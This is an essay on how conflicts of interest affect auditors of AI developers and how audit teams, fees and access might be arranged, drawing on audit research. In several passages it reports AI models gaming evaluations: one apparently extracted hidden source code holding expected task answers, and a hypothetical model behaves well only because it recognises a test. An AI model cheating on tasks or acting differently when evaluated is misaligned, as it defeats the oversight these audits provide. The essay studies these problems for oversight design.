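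Short and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of returning. Auditors tend to look again at what they noticed last time, so they overlook new problems, and they may also come to see things as the factory's managers do. In DeAngelo's formula, looking in the same places lowers the chance of discovery, while sympathy for the managers mainly lowers the chance of reporting. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody knows how many violations each factory had.

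A lower count might also reflect better judgement. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which new government inspectors recorded every violation, while experienced ones sometimes let minor violations go. A returning auditor who knows the factory could be ignoring trivial faults to concentrate on dangerous ones. Ruling this out would require knowing whether returning auditors missed serious violations as well as small ones.

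In their earlier summary, *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2014) reported that experienced and highly trained auditors carried out the most stringent audits, recording more violations. Auditors who already knew the factory tended to record fewer. An appointing body might therefore do better to have someone who has spent years testing one AI company's models audit a competitor than audit the same company for the fifth time, provided she has no stake in either.

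Research on company audits does not consistently find that familiarity does harm. *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?* found that partners who had stayed longer with a small client seemed less willing to accept aggressive claims by managers. Among large clients, the length of the relationship made no clear difference. This evidence rests on abnormal accruals, which have the weaknesses already described. Still, an auditor who has worked for a small client for years may have learned where it hides things, and may be confident enough to object.

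### Experts who judge their own field

The clearest attempt to measure both the benefit and the bias that a tie can bring comes from medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of scientists to score grant applications. A reviewer from the applicant's own field can judge the work better than others can, but may also want money to go to that field. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an early version of Li's study, estimated the size of each effect from almost 100,000 applications.

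Li needed to measure the true quality of all applications, including rejected ones. Scientists often apply when the research is nearly finished and then publish it whether or not they win the grant, so she matched each application to the articles that followed and counted how often other scientists cited them. She left out articles that appeared late enough for the grant money to have helped.

She treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Because good scientists get more citations, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should have been about equally good,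 although some had more influential reviewers from their own field.

Reviewers were biased towards related applicants. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. But related reviewers were also much better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Li estimated that treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would remove both the bias and the expertise, and would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by two to three per cent.

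The net benefit of keeping the experts was therefore small. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) describes the benefits of expertise as only "weakly" outweighing the harm from bias. Measuring quality by citations may also make the experts look better than they are. If reviewers favour a fashionable field that other scientists cite heavily, the citations will seem to confirm the reviewers' judgement.

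Li's model of the committee shows why some bias is tolerable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an application's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the committee wants to fund only those worth more than 6. A mildly biased reviewer recommends everything above 4. Her recommendations are worth 7.5 on average, so the committee should still follow them. A strongly biased reviewer recommends everything, and because his recommendations average only 5.5, the committee should ignore him. Likewise, a report from a slightly lenient auditor is still useful, but a clean report is worthless if the auditor would have cleared the company whatever she found.

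The committees also limit the influence of any one biased reviewer. They usually have 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, and the final score is the average of all the members' anonymous votes. Li's result supports including experts with ties alongside many other reviewers, but it does not show that one of them should decide the outcome alone.

Li also pointed out in an article by the American Economic Association that a field may discourage outsiders from entering if it looks like a club, even if its members are good judges. In AI auditing, this could prolong the shortage of qualified auditors if newcomers conclude that only people with friends at the developers get the work.

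### Bias without intent

A tie can affect an auditor's findings even when she doesn't intend to protect anyone. Suppose an evaluator is checking whether a model copied files it had no permission to access. She finds some odd entries in a log and asks an engineer she used to work with about them. He tells her they came from a routine test. He was always careful when they worked together, so she believes him and doesn't request the logs from a second server. When she later finds another ambiguous entry, his explanation makes that one look harmless too. She sincerely reports that she found no evidence of copying.

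She has reported everything she found, but her trust in a former colleague has made her stop looking too early. In the earlier example, this would lower the insider's probability of discovery. A drop from 0.70 to 0.55 would reduce her combined probability to about 0.39 and remove nearly all of her advantage over the outsider. Having an outsider write the report would not recover the logs she never requested.

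A study by He and colleagues suggests that closeness can lead auditors to put unwarranted trust in what an audit committee tells them. Christensen and colleagues cite a survey in which former audit partners were inclined to benefit their old firm, though this was "not necessarily intentional". They explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people judge a group more favourably when they see themselves as members, and may continue to do so after they leave. Short and colleagues draw on Moore, Tetlock and others, who wrote in 2006 about auditors' "cozy relationships" with clients. They also cite laboratory experiments, including one by Tetlock, in which cognitive biases affected financial auditors' work.

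Other researchers put more weight on deliberate choice. Wu told CUHK Business School that the trust created by social ties "facilitates collusion" between auditors and executives. His best evidence is the finding by Guan and colleagues that connected auditors earned higher fees, which looks like a returned favour and is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But He and colleagues call their own evidence on fees only suggestive, and the study of South Korea found higher fees together with better accruals, so clients might be paying more for auditors who do more work. According to Short and colleagues, most earlier research on private auditors also assumed that profit was their main motive, and therefore looked mainly for financial conflicts of interest.

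The disagreement affects which safeguards are worth having. Fines and public embarrassment can deter an auditor who knows she is hiding something, but they are less likely to change the mind of one who sincerely believes her friend. In China, regulators punish the individual auditors who sign a failed audit, yet school ties still had an effect. This might mean that much of the bias is unconscious, or only that auditors there seldom expect to be caught. The weaker effect at large audit firms fits the view that concern for reputation keeps auditors honest, while the weaker effect at a distance fits the view that closeness biases their judgement. Both explanations are probably partly right, so an appointing body should not assume that a candidate will be fair because she sincerely promises to be.

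### From accounts, factories and grants to AI

None of these studies examined people who audit AI developers. Stein and colleagues do write about AI audits, but they draw their lessons by analogy from nine other auditing regimes, including aviation safety and company accounts, and say they did not measure how effective those regimes were. When they define an auditor's independence, they give selection and payment by the auditee as examples of a conflict of interest, but not friendships or former jobs.

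Nobody could yet repeat He and colleagues' study with auditors of AI developers, because it needed thousands of audits and a later event, such as a correction of the accounts, that exposed the bad ones. The field of AI evaluation is too small to supply that many audits. It also has no general equivalent of restated accounts for when a developer's safety claim turns out to be wrong, and a fault in a developer's controls may stay hidden unless something goes badly wrong.

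The factory findings apply to some kinds of AI audit more than others. Checking whether staff obeyed a rule about copying models is fairly similar to inspecting a factory, since both involve comparing conduct with a list of requirements. The results for returning auditors are therefore a reason for concern about evaluators who repeatedly review the same developer. The concern may be greater for embedded evaluators, because they see the developer's staff almost every day, whereas a factory auditor leaves after the visit. But the developer's models and systems change within months, so a returning evaluator is less able to rely on what she saw last time.

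Judging whether a model is safe enough to release is closer to reviewing a grant. The criteria are vague, the future is uncertain, and only specialists understand the evidence. Li's results suggest that excluding everyone with ties would have a real drawback here. But NIH committees average dozens of votes, while an AI audit team may have only three or four members, so one can easily dominate. If NIH funds a mediocre project, it loses some money, and other projects may make up for it. Wrongly clearing a single dangerous model could do more harm than many correct decisions could offset, so an arrangement that does well on average may still be too risky.

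The ties in AI are often stronger than those researchers have measured. An old friendship or a block of unsold shares presumably affects an auditor more than having attended the same university as a committee member. The benefit of inside knowledge may also be larger, because accounting has detailed public standards that an outsider can study, while much of what happens inside an AI developer is known only to its staff. Both probabilities in DeAngelo's formula could therefore differ more between insiders and outsiders than they do in accounting, and existing research doesn't show which difference would be larger.

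An experiment could test whether ties affect what evaluators discover or what they report. A developer, or preferably a regulator, could plant known faults, such as a missing approval or an altered log, in a test copy of a company's records. It could then assign the copy at random to evaluators with and without ties to that company, and record which files each evaluator opened and what each reported. An evaluator who never opened the file with the fault failed at discovery, while one who noted the fault but left it out of the report failed at reporting. The evaluators would have to believe the records were real, since few people would omit a fault to protect a friend if they knew it was fake.

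## How to staff a team that includes people with ties

An appointing body that knows a candidate's ties can choose among seven safeguards. From strongest to weakest, they are exclusion, a cooling-off period, divestment (selling a financial interest), recusal, a limited technical role, review by someone without ties, and disclosure. Exclusion is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the candidate's fairness. Disclosure is the weakest because she stays on the team and readers have to allow for her bias themselves. Weaker safeguards let the team use more of her knowledge, so the choice depends on how badly the team needs it.

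### Exclusion

Excluding someone from the team is the only safeguard that works against every kind of threat they could pose to its independence, including bias they are unaware of. It suits ties that are strong, current and close to the subject, such as a job offer from the auditee or a husband who runs the department under audit.

A team that excludes someone with ties to the institution gives up some of her knowledge. It can still interview her as a witness and check her answers against the records, but it loses her judgement about evidence that nobody thought to ask her about.

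Exclusion can also fail without anyone noticing. If the excluded expert has friends on the team, they may phone her for advice, and she will then influence the findings without appearing in the report. An easy remedy is to make team members record all outside advice. The expert's replacement may also have equally strong ties that the form did not cover.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a time-limited exclusion. It addresses familiarity and self-interest threats, on the assumption that loyalties and hopes of returning fade with time. Financial audit has the most detailed rules, which differ depending on whether a person moves from the auditor to the client or from the client to the auditor.

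Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed American company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. An auditor may still take one of these jobs, but the company must then find another audit firm, which gives it a reason to wait before hiring the auditor. The SEC later extended the rule to others who oversee a client's financial reporting, but exempted most auditors who had spent ten hours or less on the audit.

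Article 22a of the European Union's Audit Directive, as amended in 2014, requires a partner with main responsibility for an audit to wait a year before joining the client's senior management, board or audit committee, or two years if the client is a listed company, a bank or an insurer.

Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a leading partner on an audit must wait before taking a senior post at a client of public importance, or the firm loses its independence. The wait ends once the client has published accounts that cover at least twelve months and that the partner did not help to audit. Suppose a company's financial year ends in December and it publishes its accounts in March. A partner who finishes the 2025 audit in March 2026, and then stops working for that client, can join it in March 2027, when the 2026 accounts appear. If she helps to plan the 2026 audit before she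 leaves in June, she must wait for the 2027 accounts, which appear in March 2028.

Under the American, European and international rules, whether someone who has moved from the client to the auditor can join the audit team depends on the period under audit. A former finance director, for example, cannot help to audit any year in which he was responsible for the accounts. None of the rules sets a fixed waiting period after that, but under the international code the firm must consider whether his earlier service still creates a threat to independence.

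AI evaluators could copy the American design by agreeing not to audit a developer for a year after it hires a member of the audit team. Staff could still accept job offers, which matters because courts in California, where several leading developers are based, refuse to enforce most agreements that stop people from changing employers. But a developer could then escape a strict evaluator by hiring someone from the audit team. The American rule gives companies no new power of this kind, because they can usually dismiss their auditors anyway. If a regulator had chosen the evaluator, the rule would also need to penalize the developer for such a hire.

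Waiting also costs more in AI than in accounting. Accounting standards change slowly, whereas an AI developer's systems may change within months.

### Inspectors who went to work for KPMG

The best-known failure in this area involved people who moved from a regulator to a firm it inspected. Inspectors at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had found many faults in audits by KPMG, one of the country's four largest audit firms. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official. He took confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, and shared the list with his new superiors. According to the SEC, one of them told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

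KPMG then hired Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB but wanted a job at KPMG, gave her confidential inspection plans in 2016 and 2017. KPMG partners used the 2016 list to secretly review the audits chosen for inspection and improve the paperwork before the inspectors saw it. Another KPMG partner reported the leak in 2017. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

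A one-year cooling-off period would have made Sweet's list nearly useless, because the PCAOB chose new audits to inspect every year. It would have done much less to stop Wada, since it doesn't restrict people who stay at the regulator. Wada still worked there when he leaked the plans through a friend who had already moved to the audit firm, where he hoped to get a job.

An AI developer would gain even more from a leak of this kind, because it could train its model to do well on the questions an evaluator planned to ask. METR, an AI evaluator, already sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codename, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model wrote. But these restrictions mainly protect the developers' secrets. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of that work.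 An appointing body should ask for the same restrictions on the audit plan, including which records the team will sample and which staff it will interview without notice.

### Selling shares

Divestment addresses the self-interest threat from owning part of the auditee or a competitor, and it is the only safeguard that removes a tie immediately. Once an engineer sells her shares in the auditee, she no longer gains financially from a favorable report, although she may still like her old colleagues.

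An auditor who sells her shares in the developer may owe tax and will miss any later rise in the price. If the developer is private, she may also be unable to sell quickly, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The developer could buy the shares back, but it would then be paying a large sum to someone about to judge it. A buyback is safer if it happens before her appointment and at a price that outside investors have recently paid. In a blind trust, a trustee manages assets without telling the owner what they are. This does not help if the trustee cannot sell the shares either, because the auditor still knows what the trust holds.

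Divestment can also fail if the auditor still owns part of the developer indirectly. Brundage and colleagues distinguish shares held directly from a stake held through an index fund, or through another company that owns part of the developer. The amount an auditor stands to lose is a better guide to her incentives than the legal form of the holding. An index fund with a small stake in the developer gives her almost no reason to be lenient, but if most of her savings are in a company whose main asset is a large stake in the developer, she has nearly the same interest as a direct shareholder.

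### Recusal

Recusal is appropriate when a tie affects only part of an audit. A researcher whose sister runs the developer's legal department could test the security of the developer's servers and withdraw from any question about its contracts. The team then needs someone else competent to answer those questions.

Team members who are recused from some of an audit's questions seldom stay separate from them for long. A researcher recused from the legal questions may find that staff left a server open because a lawyer advised them to, and by then she knows much of what those questions are about. Her colleagues also know her views, even if she leaves the room before they vote. Recusal therefore works better if the team removes her access to the relevant files, rather than just asking her not to take part.

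METR's separation of projects would make this possible, but such separation can also be relaxed for good reasons. When Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, only a small team at METR could see the draft at first. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could later share information about the report with the rest of its core staff. Keeping that information from anyone recused from the project would have needed a separate restriction.

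An auditor also can't recuse themselves from part of the work if nobody else can take it over. With a team of one, the only choice is whether to send that person. METR's *Updates* describe a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March 2026, that one METR employee carried out over three weeks. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent the same amount of time on a test of OpenAI's monitoring, published that October.

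Apollo Research avoids the boundary problem by recusing people with a financial interest from the whole evaluation, which in practice excludes them from one job. Its other published norms on conflicts apply mostly to Apollo as an organisation. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and it does not take grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, though it does have contracts with them.

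### A limited technical role

Brundage and colleagues made the most detailed staffing proposals for AI audits. They want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. If a long period would exclude too many people, recent employees could serve as subcontractors "with a very specific technical remit", but not as lead auditors. The lead auditor would hold no direct equity in the developer and would take responsibility for the audit's scope, conclusions and report. Others on the audit would have to disclose any equity they held. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, and that public registers list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

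Giving a former employee a narrow technical role addresses the threat of self-review, because she explains a system and someone else judges it. It also limits the harm she can do if she is self-interested. However, the team has to spend time checking her explanations, and it may not learn of problems outside her role. If she knows that a second system is broken but her contract is to explain only the first, she may say nothing. Her contract should therefore let her write to the lead auditor about anything she considers important.

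The proposals' main text says that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but a footnote relaxes this for everyone except the lead auditor. An analyst could own $2 million of a developer's shares while testing its models, as long as she disclosed it. If a bad finding cut the developer's value by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000, perhaps more than her fee for the audit. The bar on equity for lead auditors also covers only the company under audit, so a lead auditor could own shares in its main rival.

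### How far the shortage of experts justifies this

Brundage and colleagues defend these concessions by pointing out that many experts in frontier AI hold equity in frontier AI companies. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

This argument is stronger for shares than for past jobs. A former OpenAI engineer who has sold her shares has a tie to one developer and can audit the others. If she still owns the shares, she gains if OpenAI succeeds or its competitors fail, so she has a conflict in every audit of a frontier developer. A strict rule on equity could therefore remove many people from the field, but it would also give them a reason to sell when they can, after which they could return.

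The shortage also matters less for the lead than for the rest of the team, because an audit needs only one lead. That person must be able to plan an investigation, weigh evidence and resist pressure, skills people learn in nuclear safety or public audit as well as in AI.

The supply of experts may grow too, so exceptions justified by a shortage should have an expiry date. METR (2026) reported strong interest from candidates, and METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. But METR's chief executive has said it cannot find enough researchers, so many of those candidates presumably lack the skills it needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest training programmes and new entrants as remedies if a few auditors end up doing most of the work.

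Training can't replace knowledge of one developer's systems. Hundreds of people might be able to test a language model, but perhaps a dozen know how a particular company monitors its internal AI agents, and most of them built the monitor. An audit team has good reason to pay one of them to explain it, but her knowledge doesn't justify letting her decide whether it works or letting other team members keep their shares in the company.

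### Lead auditors who serve as a front

Brundage and colleagues concede that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They do not consider this a decisive objection, because it could happen whatever the conflict-of-interest rules were. That is true, but the rules make it more tempting. Without them, the team could name the conflicted expert as its leader, and readers would see her ties. Under the rules, she could run the audit behind someone with a clean record, and readers would trust the report more than they should.

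The main proposed remedy is to have lead auditors sign their findings. There is evidence that financial audits improved when this was required, presumably because people take more care with work that carries their name. But the Chinese auditors in the studies of school ties also signed their reports, and the ties still seemed to affect their opinions. Signing gives lead auditors a reason to check the work but doesn't make them able to do so.

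The working papers would reveal a front more reliably. They should show who chose the samples, who conducted the interviews and who first drafted each conclusion. The report should list each subcontractor's name and hours worked. An outsider could also question the lead auditor about the main findings without the subcontractor present. If the lead auditor cannot explain why the evidence supports them, he did not really lead the audit.

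### Review by someone without ties

An auditor with no ties to the institution can check the work of one who has them. This addresses the risks of self-review, familiarity and bias, and it lets the team keep its expert in an active role. The reviewer must also be competent, so the appointing body has to find a second person with scarce expertise and negotiate access for her.

A reviewer who reads only the draft will miss whatever the team did not look for. If an evaluator accepted a friend's explanation and never requested the second server's logs, the reviewer will read only that the evaluator found no copying. The reviewer should therefore choose some of the clean findings herself, go back to the auditee's records and repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues ask for documentation thorough enough to let another auditor do this. The appointing body should pick the reviewer, since a lead auditor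 may prefer a friend.

An organisation can need a reviewer with no earlier involvement even if none of its staff has a personal tie. In a footnote to its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR discloses that a few of its staff had commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts. Anthropic then revised the report in response to METR's formal review. Such comments are a normal part of reviewing, but by the end METR was partly judging text that its own advice had shaped. Someone who had seen none of the drafts would have read the final version differently.

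### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to apply and the only one that leaves the team unchanged. The others depend on it, because nobody can be recused over a conflict that only they know about. MIT (2017) says in its policy on conflicts of interest in research that managing a conflict properly depends on "full and prompt disclosure". For this purpose, MIT adds together the pay, sponsored travel and equity that a researcher gets from one source, so that several small benefits are not each dismissed as trivial.

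MIT's researchers disclose conflicts to officials who can act on them. Readers of an audit report can only decide how much to discount it, and experiments suggest that they do this badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could study the jar closely sent them suggestions. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know of this conflict, and about $24 if they did.

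The guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses became less accurate. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because they felt that a warning entitled them to. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, found support for both explanations. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could see unbiased advice beside it.

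Unlike a stranger guessing at coins in an experiment, an auditor signs her work and has a reputation to lose, and another auditor may later prove her wrong. Disclosure can also improve conduct before anyone gives advice. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict refused it more often if they would have to disclose it. The experiments are a reason to make people disclose ties early, while they can still sell shares or decline the job, and to publish the opinion of the reviewer without ties next to the team's conclusions.

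METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the assessment's report. Disclosing them there is better than on a general web page because readers see the tie and the finding together. But "where possible" leaves the hard decisions to METR, whereas Apollo's rule on financial interests leaves little to decide. Such disclosure could add information that METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report lacks. The review contains no statement about the reviewers' ties to Anthropic, and its footnote about the earlier drafts does not make clear whether the people who commented on them also wrote the review.

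A useful disclosure gives the size of the tie, the person's role in the audit and what the team did about the conflict. "Some team members hold equity in AI companies" could mean $500 or $5 million. Public registers would let journalists and rivals check such statements, but they would also expose spouses and friends, and help thieves identify people with access to a developer's secrets. A register could publish jobs and financial stakes while a regulator or other appointing body keeps family details confidential.

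### Five candidates for one audit

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer followed its own safety policy over the past twelve months. Five people apply to join the audit team. An engineer who helped build the developer's monitoring system left eight months ago and owns shares in the developer that she cannot sell. A security tester's husband works in the developer's purchasing department and also owns shares in the developer that he cannot sell. A researcher has written three papers with the developer's head of safety. Another engineer owns shares in a publicly traded rival. The last candidate has spent fifteen years auditing government programmes but has never worked on AI.

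The strict bar in this example excludes anyone who has a financial interest in a frontier developer, has a close relative at the auditee, or has worked for or published with the auditee in the past two years. The graded approach gives each person the largest role their ties allow.

| Candidate | Strict bar | Graded approach |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who left eight months ago | Excluded | Explains the systems in writing; tests nothing and sees no draft |
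| Security tester with a husband there | Excluded | Excluded |
| Co-author of the head of safety | Excluded | Designs tests in advance; recused from interviews and findings |
| Holder of a rival's shares | Excluded unless he sells | Sells his shares, then runs the technical tests |
| Public auditor | Lead auditor | Lead auditor, who writes and signs the report |

The engineer who left eight months ago worked at the developer for the first four months of the period under audit. Rules like those in financial audit would keep her off the team for that reason alone. She can still help as a paid guide, telling the team where the logs are and what each part of the monitor does. The developer would have to release her from her confidentiality agreement, and the report should disclose her shares.

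The security tester is a harder case. Her husband's job has little to do with safety, but their household owns shares that will gain value if the report is favorable, and she cannot remove that interest. Her skills are also easier to find elsewhere than the engineer's knowledge. The shares would also be a conflict in an audit of a competitor, so she might be more useful training the public auditor before the work starts.

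The head of safety's co-author could not credibly judge decisions made by such a close colleague, but he knows how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. If he writes his tests and the standard for passing them before anyone sees the results, he will have little chance to protect the head of safety later.

Now suppose the developer has three faults. Staff copied the most valuable model four times without the second approval the policy requires. The monitor misses AI agents started with an older internal tool, although its dashboard shows that it covers every agent. And the head of safety approved a release based on a test that the model probably recognised as a test.

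The public auditor, working alone under the strict bar, would find the missing approvals by comparing the record of copies with the record of approvals. She would probably accept the dashboard and the test result, because she has no reason to doubt them. She would report what she found without fear for her savings or friendships, but her honest report would miss two of the three faults.

During a review by METR, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on its models to change the reasoning they write down before they answer. Such pressure could make that reasoning less useful as a warning sign. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A good auditor from outside the field would probably not have known to ask about this pressure.

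The graded team has a better chance of finding all three faults. The former engineer can mention the older tool. If she leaves it out to protect her shares or her own work, the engineer who sold his shares can still check the developer's computing records for agents missing from the monitor's list. The co-author's tests may show that the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. The public auditor then writes up all three findings, although she depends on other people to explain two of them. A lead auditor in that position can become a front, so she should interview the head of safety herself and have an untied specialist repeat the work behind the two technical findings.

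A slightly less strict rule would provide much of this benefit. If the rule lets the rival's shareholder join once he has sold his shares, the public auditor gains a technical colleague with no remaining financial tie. The former shareholder might well find the gap in the monitor without the former engineer's help, though he would take longer and might miss the problem with the test. He and the public auditor could also question the former engineer as a witness without adding her to the team.

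The regulator should choose the graded team if it has time to enforce the roles and can pay for the extra specialist. If the audit will last only a week, nobody will have time to check the former engineer's explanations or notice that the lead auditor is just signing other people's conclusions. The two-person team would then be safer, provided it states plainly in its report which systems it did not examine. The two-person team is also better if the developer is choosing the auditors, because graded roles would give the developer several plausible ways to bring in a friend.

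## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditors

Even when auditors have no personal or financial ties to a developer, the developer can shape their report if it picks them, pays their fee, decides which records they see and approves their draft. Recusal and divestment don't remove this pressure, because it comes from the terms of the audit. An experiment in India shows how much those terms can matter.

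### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator randomly picked about half of 473 factories and changed this system for them.

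For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories, a procedure called a backcheck. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors.

Engineers also took measurements at those other factories. The ordinary auditors had reported that 7 per cent of the factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 per cent. The auditors had therefore correctly reported at most about one in eight of the violations. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, so bad instruments probably don't explain the difference.

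Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not explain all of the improvement.

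The experiment cannot show which change made auditors' reports more honest, because random assignment, central payment and backchecks all began together. The fixed fee was also high enough to pay for proper measurements, unlike many of the fees that factories negotiated. A government that copied only the central pool might see much less improvement in honesty.

The results also apply imperfectly to AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but nobody can directly measure the true probability that a model will deceive its users. The factories also had to admit the auditors, whereas most evaluators of AI developers need an invitation. Even so, the experiment is the best available evidence that changing who selects, pays and checks auditors can change what they report.

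### Fees, free credits and revenue caps

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It also says that no payment depends on an assessment's results. This policy prevents OpenAI from paying more for a favorable assessment, but OpenAI could still choose not to rehire an assessor after an unfavorable one.

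Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated their packages of loans. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy researcher Scholl, recounts that if an agency's analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An honest agency would have lost customers immediately, while a lenient one faced only penalties that came years later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

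Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to place evaluators inside the company. According to CNBC, Anthropic justified this by saying that the work was urgent and that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

METR refuses fees but accepts free credits, which it uses for its "evaluations, research, and engineering", according to METR's *Featured Research*. When an evaluator spends free credits on testing the developer's own model, the developer is doing little more than giving it access to what it is auditing. Credits for the evaluator's other research are closer to a donation, because they save it money it would otherwise have to spend. An appointing body should ask for the two amounts separately, valued at the price ordinary customers pay.

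Financial audit rules limit a firm's dependence on any one client by capping the share of the firm's income that the client can provide. Britain's ethical standard for auditors sets the cap at 10 per cent for listed clients and 15 per cent for most others, and the international code of ethics uses 15 per cent for clients of public importance. An AI evaluator with an income of $20 million that adopted the 10 per cent cap could accept at most $2 million from each developer. With five developers as clients, it would still have to find half its income elsewhere. Accenture could easily meet such a cap, but a specialist in frontier AI would need grants or a second line of business to do so.

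A large firm can also stay under a cap while one of its offices depends dangerously on a single client. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the Houston office that ran the audit. An appointing body should therefore ask what share of income the auditee provides to the office or team doing the work, as well as to the whole firm.

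### Pooled funds and insurers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Five companies at the bottom of that range would together provide $50 million, less than METR alone recently raised in commitments.

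The plan removes the link between a harsh report and the assessor's next fee, but it leaves developers some influence. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, to start the fund. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choice of assessor can stop paying. It could also keep paying but refuse to give the assessor access.

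Scholl notes that several proposals for private AI auditors rely on competition to make them improve their tests, and that assigning auditors at random would remove that incentive, because auditors would no longer win clients by having better methods. In Gujarat, the researchers could pay auditors for accuracy instead, because they could compare the auditors' readings with the backchecks. An AI fund could do this only for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a second person approved each copy of a model. For vaguer questions, it could choose assessors by the quality of their methods, as long as the developers had no vote in the choice.

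Another proposal is to have insurers assess the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also has capital at stake. An insurer that wrongly clears a developer has to pay the claims, whereas an auditor who makes the same mistake may lose some reputation.

This incentive weakens for the largest risks. An insurer can lose only what it has, so a disaster with damages ten times its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers involved, point out that AI risks could be systemic and global, unlike the risks of car accidents. Insurers also compete for customers, and a manager may earn a bonus for selling a cheap policy long before a claim arrives. Insurers don't have to publish what they learn, either. The insurer of American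 nuclear plants uses INPO's scores to set premiums, but the plants' neighbours never see the scores. An insurer might make a developer safer, but a customer who wanted to know why the developer's premium had risen would still need an auditor.

### The next invitation

An evaluator that refuses all money may still need the developer's permission to do any work. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were avoiding saying, but did not name them. Nobody has measured how often this worry changes a report, but the worry is reasonable because a company can end a voluntary arrangement without explaining why.

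Government evaluators can have the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own external testing confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version to check, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it still could not answer its most important question, whether the fix worked.

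Evaluators that depend on a company for access sometimes still report findings that reflect badly on it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, it reported detecting cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For instance, the model had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to a task. METR reported this even though it had good reason to want to test OpenAI's next model.

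The simplest protection is to agree on access for several audits in advance, so that one harsh report cannot end the relationship. Developers could also give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, as more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested in a letter they signed in September 2026. If a developer dropped the harshest group, the others would notice and could keep pursuing that group's questions.

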